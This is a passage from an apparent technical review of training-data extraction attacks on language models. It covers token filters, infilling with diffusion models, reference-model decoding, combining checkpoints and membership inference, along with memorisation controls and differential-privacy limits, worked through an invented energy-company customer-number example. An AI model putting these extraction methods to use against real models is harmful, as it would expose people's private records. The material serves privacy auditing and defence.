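The main comparison used Llama 3.1 8B and about 900,000 overlapping 50-token runs of web text from the Pile. Top-40 sampling extracted no more than about 1.5% of the runs, even with 100,000 queries each, because the others contained a token outside the top 40. The lowest-ranked correct token ranked 126,122nd, so k would have to be at least that large for the model to be able to generate every run. As in the Enron measurements, top-40 sampling extracted less than greedy decoding when there were few queries and the required success probability was high, and the best k changed with the number of queries.

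The rank-based estimate was consistently higher than the fixed-setting results. The method almost guarantees this, so the comparison shows how much a fixed setting might miss, but not how much a real attacker would recover.

Text tended to be easier to extract from larger models, and code and books were more extractable than other kinds of pre-training text. In the fine-tuned GPT-2, emails were especially vulnerable if their text was repetitive, as in form emails and standard notices, or so unusual that few continuations were plausible after the prefix. Liu and colleagues warn that aggressively removing near-duplicates could therefore backfire by making the remaining text more distinctive. This hypothesis is based on correlations, and they didn't test it by retraining a model on deduplicated data.

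Training texts were easier to extract than unseen ones at every value of b, but for the fine-tuned GPT-2 the gap was generally small. Some unseen texts were also easy to extract. The gap between training and unseen emails grew with the length of the run, which is a reason to be cautious about results for short runs.

The bound applies only to exact copies. Liu and colleagues argue that lowering the probability of a text should also lower the average probability of close variants, if similar texts have similar probabilities per token. They checked this assumption on nearby texts, but their estimate of how quickly probabilities change with distance covers only 95% of the pairs. An evaluator worried about near-copies should measure them directly, as Cooper and colleagues did for OLMo 2.

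### Restricting what users can see and set

Liu and colleagues also tested defences on books from a collection called BookSum. They counted a passage as extractable if its estimated cost was no more than 2³² queries:

| Model and service | Extractable share |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% |
| Tulu 3 with ParaPO | 0.4% |
| Tulu 3 with ParaPO and limits on the service | 0.03% |

Tulu 3 is a version of Llama trained to follow instructions, and ParaPO is further training that discourages word-for-word copying. Together they reduced the extractable share fiftyfold, and limiting the service reduced it by another factor of about 13. Training GPT-2 with differential privacy also helped, but stricter privacy settings brought only limited further gains.

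At 500 queries a minute, the limit that More and colleagues reported for GPT-4 in 2024, an attacker would need 16 years to reach the threshold of 2³² queries. The 20% figure therefore includes passages that few attackers could extract in practice.

The last row of the table is weaker evidence than it looks. The main limit Liu and colleagues propose is a smaller m, which lowers the estimate automatically because the algorithm then replaces 1/r with a smaller number for more tokens. The estimated fall is realistic only if the service also stops users from changing the sampling. Liu and colleagues recommend combining the two restrictions but don't report how much each contributes. They also suggest limiting query rates, blocking users who appear to be probing for training data, and interrupting answers that overlap with protected text, but did not test these measures.

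A service that fixes its sampling settings can still leak text that the model has memorised well. The suffix of 50 first-ranked tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, is an example. Fixing the temperature at 1 with no top-k or nucleus cut-off reduces the chance of extracting this suffix in one query from 100% to 0.5%, which raises b from 0 to 7.6. However, an attacker with 1,000 queries still succeeds 99% of the time.

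The energy company would get more protection by also limiting queries. If it removes token bans, fixes the temperature at 1 and prevents users from continuing partial answers, the chance of extracting the customer number falls to 0.07% per query. At that rate, an attacker with 1,000 queries would still obtain the number at least once 52% of the time, compared with 3.6% for an attacker with 50 queries.

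## Other side information: surrounding text, reference models and repeated access

Knowing a secret's format lets an attacker exclude invalid strings but doesn't help rank the valid ones. Other kinds of side information can help rank them, such as the rest of the document, a second model to compare with, or older versions of the same model.

### Text on both sides of a gap

The usual extraction test supplies only the text before the secret. An attacker who has a redacted copy of the document also has the text after it. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it can't use the later text while generating the missing part. But the attacker can use that text afterwards to compare candidates, because the probability of a candidate given the text on both sides is proportional to

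P(candidate | text before) × P(text after | text before and candidate)

Suppose an email starts "Dear Mrs", followed by a gap, and goes on to discuss a meter at 12 Mill Lane. The model gives "Smith" a probability of 0.02 and "Okafor" 0.001. If the rest of the email has a probability of 10⁻¹² after "Smith" and 10⁻¹⁰ after "Okafor", the products are 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ and 10⁻¹³, so the full email makes "Okafor" five times as probable as "Smith".

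Diffusion language models can use the later text directly. They start with masked positions and fill them in over several steps, using the text on both sides. Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, fine-tuned two such models, LLaDA 8B and Dream 7B, on 10,000 Enron emails, along with Llama 2 7B, an ordinary model. They then measured how many email addresses each attack recovered:

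| Attack | LLaDA 8B | Dream 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding from the text before | 16.3% | 2.9% | 35.9% |
| 16 samples, ranked using the text after | 23.4% | 4.7% | 49.9% |
| Filling the gap directly | 40.5% | 10.8% | Not possible |

The later text helped with every model, though the ordinary model still leaked the most.

Before fine-tuning, LLaDA filled in only 1.4% of the addresses correctly. Wang and Asokan take the increase as proof that the model recovered strings from its training data. But fine-tuning on Enron emails also teaches a model how Enron addresses usually look, and the surrounding email often contains the person's name. A model fine-tuned on other Enron emails would be a better control. Recovery of phone numbers rose from 0.3% to 28.9%, which is more convincing because phone numbers are harder to work out from a name.

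The direct attack also uses one mask for each missing token, so the attacker knows the secret's exact length in tokens. A real redaction would usually hide the length, which might lower the recovery rate.

The position of the known text affects extraction even when its length stays the same. In a separate test on 100-token passages, the fully fine-tuned LLaDA exactly reproduced 0.18% of passages when given the first 50 tokens, and 0.41% when given the first 25 and last 25. Diffusion models can also recover prompts from responses. After training on 10,000 prompt-response pairs, LLaDA exactly recovered 3.4% of the prompts from their responses, so publishing a chatbot's answer might expose the question.

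### Candidates for redacted personal data

*Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (2023) defines the recovery of redacted details as a game in which the attacker receives a training sentence with the personal details masked and has to reconstruct one of them. An attacker who also has a list of candidates can simply score each one.

A list of candidates can narrow the search far more than a known format. If an attacker has 200 leaked customer numbers and wants the one that belongs in a particular email, the list leaves 7.6 bits of uncertainty, compared with 19.9 for an unknown six-digit number. It also raises the baseline success rate for three guesses to 1.5%.

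Without a list, the attacker has to generate the candidates. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *R.R.*, give the model the whole masked text and ask it to repeat the text with the gaps filled. After several attempts, they collect the names, dates and other details that the model has supplied, put each one into the gap, and compute the loss, which is the average negative log-probability per token from the gap onwards. They compare the fine-tuned model's loss L with the loss R of the public model it was built from:

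score = (L − (R + b)) ÷ (R + b)

The attack selects the candidate with the lowest score. The comparison penalises common names, which have a low loss in both models. A larger constant b reduces the influence of the public model.

With Llama 3.1 8B, the first choice was correct for 33.3% of the details in Enron emails, compared with 19.1% for an earlier method that generates candidates from the preceding text and ranks them by probability. On two other datasets, the rates were 25.7% compared with 13.2%, and 28.9% compared with 11.7%. Most of the improvement probably comes from better candidates. In one test with the same candidates, ranking by the relative difference from R instead of by L alone increased the number of correct details only from 1,627 to 1,689.

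An attacker may know much less than the full redacted record. In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) study attackers who know only a person's name, and others who also have demographic details, a few keywords, a two-sentence summary or the redacted record. The researchers planted synthetic email addresses, cities and dates of birth in medical and legal conversations, and found that even limited context could substantially increase recovery.

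Their method compares each candidate's probability after a prompt about the person with its probability after a general prompt such as "The date of birth is", so it needs no second model. Suppose 1 January 1980 has a probability of 0.01 after both prompts, while 17 March 1962 has 0.002 after the personal prompt and 0.00002 after the general one. The second date is less probable after either prompt, but the person's name makes it a hundred times more likely, so it is the better guess.

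### Text placed before the prefix

An attacker can also add text before the usual prefix, much as many services retrieve documents related to a question and put them in the prompt. Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, measured the effect on 50,000 passages of web text with 32-token suffixes. They computed p_z with the prefix alone, with the prefix preceded by the most related document from a collection of 67,655, and with the prefix preceded by the least related one. They counted a suffix as extractable if p_z was above about 1 in 9 million, the probability at which about 6 million queries give an even chance of success.

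The results for Llama 3 8B Instruct are below. The last two columns follow from the overlaps that they report.

| Prefix length in tokens | Extractable from prefix alone | Extractable with related document | Lost by adding the document | Gained by adding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 116 | 95 | 28 | 7 |
| 64 | 384 | 387 | 23 | 26 |
| 128 | 659 | 672 | 24 | 37 |

Satvaty and colleagues conclude that added text prevents extraction more often than it enables it. For this model and related documents, that holds only with the shortest prefix. An attacker who tries the prefix both with and without the added text extracts about 6% more suffixes than with the prefix alone, but needs a second set of queries. Knowing more of the original text helps far more. Lengthening the prefix from 32 to 128 tokens raises the number of extractable suffixes more than fivefold.

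The change was largest for suffixes close to the threshold, but it could also be very large for an individual text. One example, chosen for its large difference, is the opening of Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn". Putting a forum question about a word for someone who loves silence before the poem's opening raised the suffix's p_z from about 1 in 1.7 billion to 1 in 6,700.

Some of the suffixes they count may not be memorised. In another of their examples, the prefix already contains every word of the suffix, so the model only has to copy. All three models they tested also had much lower extraction probabilities when the prefix was inside a chat message and the suffix had to start the reply. Results from plain continuation may therefore overstate the risk from a chat window.

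### Comparing with a reference model

A second model can help an attacker choose each token as well as rank finished candidates. If both models give a token a high probability, it may simply be common. If only the target model does, it may come from memorised text. Chen and Shokri (2026), in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, use this in a method called membership decoding, which works as follows:

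1. Get the target model's 20 most probable next tokens and their probabilities.
2. Get the reference model's probability for each of these tokens, given the same preceding text.
3. Score each token as 2P ÷ ((1 + α)R + 1 − α), where P is its probability in the target model and R its probability in the reference model.
4. Add the token with the highest score to the text and repeat.

The setting α controls how much the reference model counts. Chen and Shokri use 0.5, which simplifies the score to 4P ÷ (1 + 3R). The following invented example shows the first position of a customer number that starts with 4:

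| Next token | Target model, P | Reference model, R | Score | P ÷ R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 1.04 | 6 |
| ( | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.04 | 100 |

Greedy decoding picks 0, with or without a digits-only filter. Membership decoding picks 4. Dividing P by R would pick 9, because its tiny reference probability makes the ratio huge. In Chen and Shokri's tests, this ratio recovered almost nothing, even for suffixes that greedy decoding recovered perfectly.

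The score protects against such errors, but it also limits what the attack can correct. Since 1 + 3R lies between 1 and 4, a token's score lies between P and 4P. The correct token therefore can't overtake one that is more than four times as probable. A filter has no such limit, because it removes the wrong token completely. The two methods correct different errors under greedy decoding:

| Situation at one position | Digits-only filter | Membership decoding |
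|---|---|---|
| A word is slightly more probable than the correct digit | Corrects it | May correct it |
| A word is over four times as probable as the correct digit | Corrects it | Cannot correct it |
| A wrong digit is slightly more probable than the correct one | Cannot correct it | May correct it |
| The correct digit ranks below the top 20 tokens | Corrects it | Cannot correct it |
| The correct digit already ranks first | Keeps it | May replace it with a wrong token |

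The filter corrects an error only if the correct digit ranks first among the digits. An attacker who can use both the filter and the score could filter first and then apply the score to the remaining digits, much as Nie and colleagues combined a filter with a score for code models.

### How many wrong tokens membership decoding corrects

Chen and Shokri tested five Pythia models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, on 1,000 training texts from each of seven sources. The attacker had to recover the last ten tokens of each text. The reference model was Pythia 70M, which has only 70 million parameters. They grouped the suffixes by the number of tokens that did not rank first when the model was given the true preceding text:

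| Tokens not ranked first | Greedy decoding | Membership decoding, average per model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 84–88% |
| 1 | 0% | 5–9% |
| 2 | 0% | 0.2–0.8% |

Membership decoding can thus correct one wrong token in a small share of cases, and rarely two. It also loses some suffixes that greedy decoding would have returned, because the attacker doesn't know which positions need correcting and applies the score everywhere. For Pythia 6.9B, 10.5% of the suffixes had no wrong token and 8.2% had one, so at the average rates, switching from greedy to membership decoding would lose more suffixes than it gained. This estimate is rough because the rates vary between sources, but it suggests using membership decoding for a second guess after a greedy one.

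For suffixes with one wrong token, length made little difference. With Pythia 2.8B, the method recovered 6.6% of them at ten tokens and 6.0% at fifty. With OLMo 7B, it recovered 4.9%. Drawing ten samples or using beam search did not do significantly better on the Pythia models and took more computation.

Chen and Shokri describe the 89.5% of suffixes with at least one wrong token as "partially memorized". This label is too strong, because ordinary language is predictable and models also rank many tokens of unseen text first. When five of a suffix's ten tokens are wrong, the model may have predicted the other five without memorizing them.

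The reference model, Pythia 70M, was trained on the same collection as the larger models, so it may also have memorised some of the targets. A reference model trained without the planted email would give the energy company a clean baseline.

### Ranking and confirming guesses

Membership inference means working out whether a text was in a model's training data. An attacker can use it to rank finished candidates. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine compared eleven ways of doing this in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (December 2025). They used GPT-Neo 1.3B and 1,000 training examples with 50-token prefixes and suffixes. For each prefix, they generated 20 candidates and chose the one with the best score.

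Ranking by the model's own probability chose the right suffix 50.8% of the time, and the best of the other methods reached about 51%. Generating more candidates helped more than changing the ranking method, since the rate was 45.0% with only one candidate. These rates are high because the benchmark's designers chose examples that are fairly easy to extract. The comparison doesn't include a separate reference model, so it doesn't contradict the results for membership decoding.

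The scores were more useful for deciding whether to trust the chosen suffix. Al Sahili and colleagues measured this by the chance that a randomly chosen correct suffix scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% means the score is useless. The model's probability for the suffix gave 82.6%. Comparing that probability with and without the true prefix raised this to 87.9%. But if the attacker accepted only 5% of the wrong suffixes, the better score identified only 41% of the correct ones, compared with 37% for plain probability.

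The advantage was also inconsistent across two small models fine-tuned on emails containing phone numbers. The prefix comparison did slightly better than plain probability on Qwen 2.5 1.5B and worse on Llama 3.2 1B. An attacker who can see token probabilities should probably start with the simplest score.

A service that blocks verbatim training text can also accidentally confirm a guess about what was in the training data, even if the model never memorised the text, as Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) show in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*.

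### Several prompts, model sizes and checkpoints

Companies often release a model in several sizes and update it over time. Each version may have memorised different parts of the same training data. More and colleagues tested an attacker who combines the outputs of these versions, using 100,000 training sequences and Pythia models of five sizes. They also varied the prompt and used checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. They counted a suffix as extracted if any combination of prompt and model returned it.

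Longer prompts generally worked better, but some suffixes appeared only with shorter prompts. Removing or masking words inside the prompt greatly reduced extraction, while adding random characters in front of it did less damage and occasionally produced a new suffix. Combining checkpoints had the largest effect of any single change, raising the extraction rate to more than 1.5 times that of any one checkpoint. Varying two things at once, such as prompt length and checkpoint, extracted two to three times as much as the standard setup. In their published abstract, More and colleagues summarise the overall increase as a doubling.

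They also tested 2,000 personal details from the Pile. The best single model produced 22.2% of them, all model sizes combined produced 31.0%, and all checkpoints combined produced 33.1%. Removing duplicates from the training data lowered the rates, but combined attacks still extracted more than the best single attack. The combined rate after deduplication was about the same as the best single rate for models trained on the original data.

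These figures assume that the attacker can recognise the right answer. More and colleagues checked each output against the training data, and they acknowledge that a real attacker would need resources for both the extra queries and the checking. Trying ten prompt lengths on eleven checkpoints, as in their test of OLMo, produces 110 answers. An attacker with three login attempts has to choose among them, and submitting the most frequent ones could miss a suffix that only one checkpoint returns. Luck is not the main concern, because 110 random guesses at a six-digit number would succeed only 0.01% of the time.

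An evaluator should also compare the combined attack with one that makes the same number of sampled queries to a single model. Otherwise, some of the apparent benefit of having several models may come from making more attempts.

### What each kind of knowledge costs and adds

These experiments used different models, targets and measures of success, so the gains in the following table can't be compared with one another. Each gain applies only to the comparison described beside it.

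| Knowledge | What the attacker needs | What it added in one test |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Usually public information, plus a way to ban tokens | Doubled the real keys found when added to a scoring model |
| Text after the secret | A redacted copy of the record | Raised LLaDA's recovery of email addresses from 16.3% to 40.5% |
| Related text before the prefix | Public documents and a second set of queries | About 6% more suffixes from Llama 3 8B |
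| Reference model | A model with the same tokens, plus the target's token probabilities | Recovered 5–9% of suffixes with one wrong token |
| Several checkpoints | Access to older versions, plus a way to check answers | Raised recovery of personal details from 22.2% to 33.1% |

A redacted record is probably the hardest of these to get, because attackers usually need a leak or a legal disclosure to obtain one. Reference models are easy to find for open models, but an attacker may have to train one for a commercial model. Access to old checkpoints depends on the developer, who can withdraw them from a hosted service but can't recall weights people have already downloaded.

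The energy company can compare the attacks fairly by planting many customer numbers in the training data and running every attack on the same numbers, with the same limit on guesses. It should also test the attacks in combination. If an attack using an old checkpoint and one using the text after the number recover mostly the same numbers, an attacker gains little by combining them.

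## Checking that a recovery is memorisation and deciding what it proves

Filters, candidate lists and repeated access give an attacker more guesses or better ones, which also raises the chance of finding a secret by luck. Before the energy company treats a recovered customer number as memorised, it has to know how often the same attack would recover a number that was not in the training data.

### Why a filter also helps with unseen secrets

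A digits-only filter removes words and punctuation whether or not the model has learned the number. In the six-digit example, it multiplied the chance per query by 21.4 both for the memorised number and for a number the model knew nothing about. With 500,000 queries, the chance that each number appears at least once is:

| | Unfiltered | Digits only |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised number | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
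| Unseen number | 2.3% | 39% |

The attack on the memorised number had no room to improve, but the filter made success by luck seventeen times as likely. An evaluator who measured the rate of lucky successes without the filter, and then applied that 2.3% to the filtered attack, would greatly underestimate how often it succeeds by luck.

A filter can raise p_z more for unseen secrets than for memorised ones. Take a six-digit number. If the model has memorised it and gives digits a total probability of 0.95 at each position, the filter raises p_z only 1.36 times, but if the model hasn't seen it and gives digits a total of 0.5, the filter raises p_z 64 times. A high probability of digits without the filter is itself a sign of memorisation, and the filter hides it, which is a good reason to report both the filtered and unfiltered rates.

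### Ten thousand guesses at a four-digit code

Suppose the company also gives each customer a random four-digit code for telephone calls. There are only 10,000 codes, so an attacker who tries them all will find the right one without using the model. Random guesses do slightly worse because some are repeats:

| Guesses | All different | Random, with repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 9.5% |
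| 10,000 | 100% | 63% |
| 23,025 | 100% | 90% |

A model that picks each digit with equal probability would therefore make every code (n, p)-discoverably extractable with n = 23,025 and p = 0.9. The definition measures only how often a code appears, so the evaluator has to establish why the code appears.

A fixed threshold on p_z doesn't solve this. In their work on books, Cooper and colleagues require a p_z of at least 0.1% to exclude chance matches. That is a demanding threshold for 50 tokens of prose, but a model restricted to digits would reach it by chance on a payment card's three-digit security code.

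### Unseen secrets of the same kind

The most direct control is to run the same attack on text that was not in the training data. Hayes and colleagues did this for Pythia 2.8B with 10,000 emails from a 2007 collection used to test spam filters. With 500,000 queries and a required success probability of 90%, the model generated 0.3% of the unseen suffixes, compared with 4.4% of the suffixes from Enron emails in its training data. When they lowered the required probability to 10%, the unseen rate stayed below 1% with very many queries, while the training rate passed 5%.

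If the two sets of emails were equally predictable, luck would account for about one in fifteen of the recoveries at the 90% setting. They may not be, since either the spam or the company correspondence may contain more stock phrases. The control still makes it unlikely that luck explains most of the Enron results.

The control from Hayes and colleagues can't be reused for a filtered attack. They used top-40 sampling, which rules out many suffixes. A filter applied before the top-40 cut can make some of them possible again, including suffixes that weren't in the training data. The evaluator has to rerun the control with the same filter, sampling settings, number of queries and rule for choosing guesses as the attack.

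An evaluator who plants the targets can easily build a more closely matched set of unseen secrets. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) took email addresses and phone numbers from one collection of records, put 800 in the fine-tuning data and kept another 1,000 out. The two groups did not differ significantly in target length or in the mix of emails and phone numbers. However, they used the unseen group to compare how well the models predicted each kind of record, and reported extraction rates only for the trained group.

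Their other control was the number of copies. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B with the same 50 secrets repeated different numbers of times:

| Copies in the training data | Secrets recovered by greedy decoding |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 36% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 20 | 95% |
| 50 | 98% |

The prompts and secrets stayed the same, so guessing from the prompt can't explain the increase.

### A model trained without the target

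Running the attack on secrets that were not in the training data shows how often it succeeds by luck, but a particular number might also be deducible from other training text. A customer number could appear in a second email, for example, or follow a pattern based on the postcode. The evaluator can check for this by training the model again without the target email and repeating the attack. If the new model returns the number just as often, the email did not cause the recovery.

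The control model should be as capable as the model being tested. Liu and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with the much older and smaller GPT-2 on 483,485 passages of web text, and 82.4% of the passages were easier for Llama to produce. Some of that difference must come from Llama being better at predicting English in general, so the comparison can't show that it memorised 82.4% of the passages.

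Outsiders usually can't retrain a commercial model. Che and colleagues prove that querying the released model can't, in general, show whether its training depended on a particular document, because two training processes can produce identical models even though only one of them depended on it. An evaluator who plants a random secret in the training data avoids this problem, because nothing else in the data can be related to the secret.

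The energy company could plant 200 emails, train one model on half of them and a second model on the other half, and attack all 200 numbers in both. Each model would be the control for the 100 numbers that only the other had seen, giving 200 unseen cases in total. With three guesses per number, the chance of recovering at least one of these by luck is 0.06%. For four-digit codes it is 5.8%. Several recoveries of unseen numbers would suggest a fault in the test, such as a filter that depends on the answer. But finding none in 200 only rules out rates above about 1.5% with 95% confidence, so the company still has to calculate the baseline of 3 in 1,000,000 rather than measure it with this test.

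### Guessing from side information alone

The baseline has to account for clues in the prompt. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tested three multilingual models on emails and phone numbers in 32 languages. They measured the overlap between each prompt and its target, based on the longest string they share. For the largest model, the average overlap was 0.85 for the phone numbers it recovered and 0.18 for those it didn't. Many of the recovered numbers followed a fax number or extension that differed by only a digit or two.

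When the attacker supplied only personal details such as a name, 143 of the 172 email addresses recovered from this model were Gmail addresses, mostly built from the person's name. The models could also reconstruct addresses that were not in their training data. When Luo and colleagues excluded prompts with an overlap of 0.5 or more, recovery fell almost to zero.

They conclude that earlier studies greatly overestimated the leakage of personal data. Their evidence is strong for name-based email addresses. But excluding prompts with clues also excludes memorised details that follow a clue, so the remaining rate may understate memorisation. Comparing seen and unseen details with the same overlap is fairer. Luo and colleagues did this for the models' probabilities and found very similar trends in both groups. They studied only pre-training, though, and Noor and colleagues found that fine-tuning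 on repeated records can cause far more memorisation.

The baseline also depends on how people choose their secrets. If customers pick their own four-digit codes and 10% pick 1234, guessing 1234 succeeds 10% of the time, even though a code such as 7302 looks hard to guess. Che and colleagues found a similar effect with canaries written by a language model. They grouped the canaries by min-entropy, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability of the most likely secret. Guessing without the trained model reproduced 32.1% of the canaries below about 9 bits and none of the 39 above that.

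### What a success or a failure proves

An attacker who can ban tokens can also do everything an ordinary user can, since banning is optional. If this attacker's strongest attack fails, weaker attacks fail too, so a safety claim that holds against this attacker is stronger than one shown to hold only against an ordinary user.

A successful attack is weaker evidence of danger when it depends on more assumptions about the attacker, because fewer people could carry it out. In the company's example, an attacker who has the original email, bans everything except digits and uses greedy decoding gets the number in one query. With the same email but no token bans or temperature setting, an attacker has a 0.07% chance of success per query. Someone who has never seen the email may have no useful prompt at all.

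If side information alone explains a success rate, that rate is not evidence of memorisation, whoever the attacker is. Similarly, someone who tries all 10,000 four-digit codes will find the right one, which shows only that the login page allows too many attempts.

A failed attack is reassuring only if the evaluator tried something close to the attacker's best method. Noor and colleagues recovered none of the planted secrets from models fine-tuned with differential privacy, either in 9,600 greedy attempts or with ten random samples per secret. They warn that extraction may still be possible. Ten samples would find a secret with a p_z of 0.1% only 1% of the time, and the attacks used no token filter.

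The choice of prompt can matter even more. Che and colleagues fine-tuned models to produce a secret after an unusual trigger phrase. The trigger recovered the secret at least 98% of the time. The opening of the secret's document essentially never did, so an evaluator who tried only that prompt would have declared the model safe.

### Which attacker to measure

Hayes and colleagues want a test that reflects the risk of extraction, roughly matches what a typical user can do, and can be run by developers on production models without retraining them. They therefore care more about a long but natural prompt than about a short, strange one that works equally well. But their test assumes the user already has 50 tokens of the training text, which most people would not, and it leaves out anyone determined enough to combine several methods.

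More and colleagues argue for measuring the combined attacker, who tries many prompts and several versions of a model, and for counting a text as vulnerable if any attempt returns it. They consider the objection that enough variations would make any sentence extractable, and reply that earlier studies failed to extract information a model lacked even with optimised prompts. That reply is good for 50-token passages but not for four-digit codes, which a model could produce by chance. Their test on personal details counted any appearance within the first 100 tokens as a success, and they report no success rate for details the models had not seen. Some of the increase in success rate from 22.2% to 33.1% could therefore be luck.

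Liu and colleagues prefer to assess the worst case, because a single extraction can do irreversible harm however rare extraction is on average, and because a worst-case bound is a consistent way to compare defences. They admit that real attackers are less powerful than the attacker they assume. Overstating the risk also has a downside, since strong defences can make a model less useful. In tests by Noor and colleagues, differential privacy reduced Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy on a language-reasoning task from 79% to 47%.

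What to measure depends on the decision the measurement will inform. A company setting query limits for a chat service needs the extraction rate for the people who use it. A company about to publish a model's weights should measure the worst case, because it can't withdraw them later.

Liu and colleagues also object to judging extraction by its gain over a baseline. They argue that a famous passage may be easy to guess, but that doesn't make it acceptable for a model to reproduce it, and that the baseline for ordinary language is hard to estimate. Che and colleagues take the opposite view, that a measure of memorisation should exclude what anyone could have guessed. Which view is right depends on the harm. In a copyright dispute, the output may matter wherever it came from, whereas revealing a customer number does harm only if the model gives an attacker a better chance than guessing.

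Cooper and colleagues treat a p_z of 0.1% as scientific evidence of extraction, but say that the practical risk may be limited if copying a passage takes thousands of prompts. They also note that later work, using a different search method, could often recover a nearly exact copy of such passages in one attempt, so the number of queries needed depends on the attack.

### A report for the six-digit number

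The company should start its report with the conditions of the test:

| Item | Condition |
|---|---|
| Target | One random six-digit number, in one copy of one planted email |
| Prompt | The email up to "Your customer number is #" |
| Other side information | Six characters, all digits |
| Filter | The ten digit tokens at every position, with output limited to six tokens |
| Sampling | Temperature 1, no top-k or nucleus cut-off |
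| Queries | 1,000 |
| Guesses | Three, the most frequent six-digit outputs |
| Secrecy | The person who designed the attack did not know the number |
| Control | The same model trained without the email |

The results below follow from the probabilities in the earlier example. The control model spreads its probability evenly over the digits.

| Result | Unfiltered | Digits only |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per query | 0.073% | 1.56% |
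| Chance per query, control model | 0.000005% | 0.0001% |
| Number appears in 1,000 outputs | 52% | Over 99.9% |
| Number appears in 1,000 outputs, control model | 0.005% | 0.1% |
| Number is among the three guesses | About 19% | Over 99.9% |
| Baseline for three guesses | 0.0003% | 0.0003% |

The company can conclude that its model memorised the number. Probability supports this even without the control model. The probabilities of all possible numbers add up to at most 1, so no more than 64 numbers can have a probability of 1/64 (1.56%) or higher. A number drawn at random has at most a 64 in a million chance of being one of them.

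The report can also state that an outsider who has the email's text and can ban tokens would almost certainly get into the account within three login attempts. Without token bans, the chance is about one in five. It can't give a rate for people who don't have the email, or for attackers who can lower the temperature.

The company also shouldn't present the result as typical of all customers. In the main comparison by Noor and colleagues, greedy decoding after ordinary fine-tuning recovered at most 0.8% of secrets that appeared once, but 46% to 100% of those that appeared 50 times. In a second set of tests, with training settings chosen separately for each model, it recovered up to 30% of secrets that appeared once and at least 94% of those that appeared 50 times. A customer who writes to the company every month could be at much greater risk than the planted number suggests, so the company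 should repeat the test with as many copies as its real records contain.

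## What formal guarantees promise against an attacker with side information

The energy company's report covers one attack on one model. Someone with a better prompt or filter might extract more training data, and the company can't test every prompt and filter. A guarantee about the training method can limit every attack, including those nobody has invented yet. Differential privacy is the best-known guarantee of this kind.

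### Differential privacy as a limit on guessing

Training involves random choices, so the same data can produce many different models. A training method is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ in one record and any set S of possible models,

P(model is in S after training on one dataset) ≤ e^ε × P(model is in S after training on the other)

At ε = 0, the record has no effect on the model. At ε = 2, it can make any outcome at most 7.4 times as likely. Developers usually achieve such a bound by limiting how much each example can change the model in a training step and then adding random noise. This typically gives a slightly weaker guarantee, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, which adds a small number δ to the bound.

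Che and colleagues derive a limit on extraction from the guarantee. Let the baseline κ be an attacker's best chance of including the secret among m guesses using side information alone. They prove that an attacker who also has the model succeeds with probability at most 1 − f(κ).

The function f describes how hard it is to tell from a model whether a record was in its training data. Suppose a test for this gives false alarms with probability α on models trained without the record. Then f(α) is the lowest probability with which the test could miss the record in models trained with it. For an ε-differentially private method,

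1 − f(κ) = the smaller of e^ε × κ and 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − κ)

When κ is small, the limit is e^ε × κ. Under (ε, δ)-differential privacy, it is at most δ + e^ε × κ.

The proof turns the attack into a test of whether the email was in the training data. An evaluator who knows the secret number answers "yes" whenever the attacker's guesses include it. If the model never saw the email, this happens with probability at most κ, so the evaluator gives a false alarm at most that often. The guarantee then limits how often the evaluator answers "yes" when the email was in the data, which is how often the attack succeeds.

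For three guesses at a random six-digit number, κ is 3 in 1,000,000. With ε = 2, the guarantee limits the chance of success to about 0.002%. Over 99.9% of filtered attacks on the company's invented model recovered its number, so its training can't have met that guarantee. Even a single success would be evidence at the usual 5% level that ε is above 9.7, because at 9.7 or less, three guesses would succeed in under 5% of training runs with a fresh random number.

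### Filters and new facts

The limit covers any secret-oblivious attack, meaning one whose prompts, filters and guesses don't depend on the secret itself. The proof makes no assumption about how the attacker derives guesses from the model. The attacker may ban every token except digits, apply a different rule at each position, lower the temperature or read the model's weights. The company therefore doesn't need a separate calculation for each filter.

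A filter based on known facts also leaves κ unchanged, because the baseline already includes those facts. The figure of 3 in 1,000,000 assumes the attacker knows the secret is a six-digit number. Banning letters helps the attacker make better use of the model but adds no knowledge about the number.

A new fact about the secret does change κ. Learning the first two digits raises κ a hundredfold, and the limit rises with κ until the limit nears 100%. This happens whether the attacker uses the digits in a filter, puts them in the prompt or only uses them to discard wrong guesses.

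The attacker may also have access to more than one model. Che and colleagues point out that a guarantee for the final model doesn't cover someone who observes training, unless the guarantee applies to the whole training run. More and colleagues' attack on several checkpoints would be an example of this kind of access. If the company releases several models trained on the same emails, the values of ε add up, so two models, each with ε = 2, have a combined ε of 4.

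### How unpredictable the secret must be

Rearranging the limit gives a condition that the company can check before training. To keep the success rate of m guesses at or below τ, it is enough that

min-entropy of the secret ≥ ε × log₂ e + log₂(m / τ)

where log₂ e is about 1.44. For ε = 2, 100 guesses and a risk limit of 1%, the requirement is

2 × 1.44 + log₂(100 / 0.01) = 2.9 + 13.3 = 16.2 bits

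A random six-digit number meets this easily, but the result changes with the attacker's knowledge:

| What the attacker knows | Min-entropy in bits | Baseline for 100 guesses | Limit at ε = 2 | At least 16.2 bits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six digits | 19.9 | 0.01% | 0.07% | Yes |
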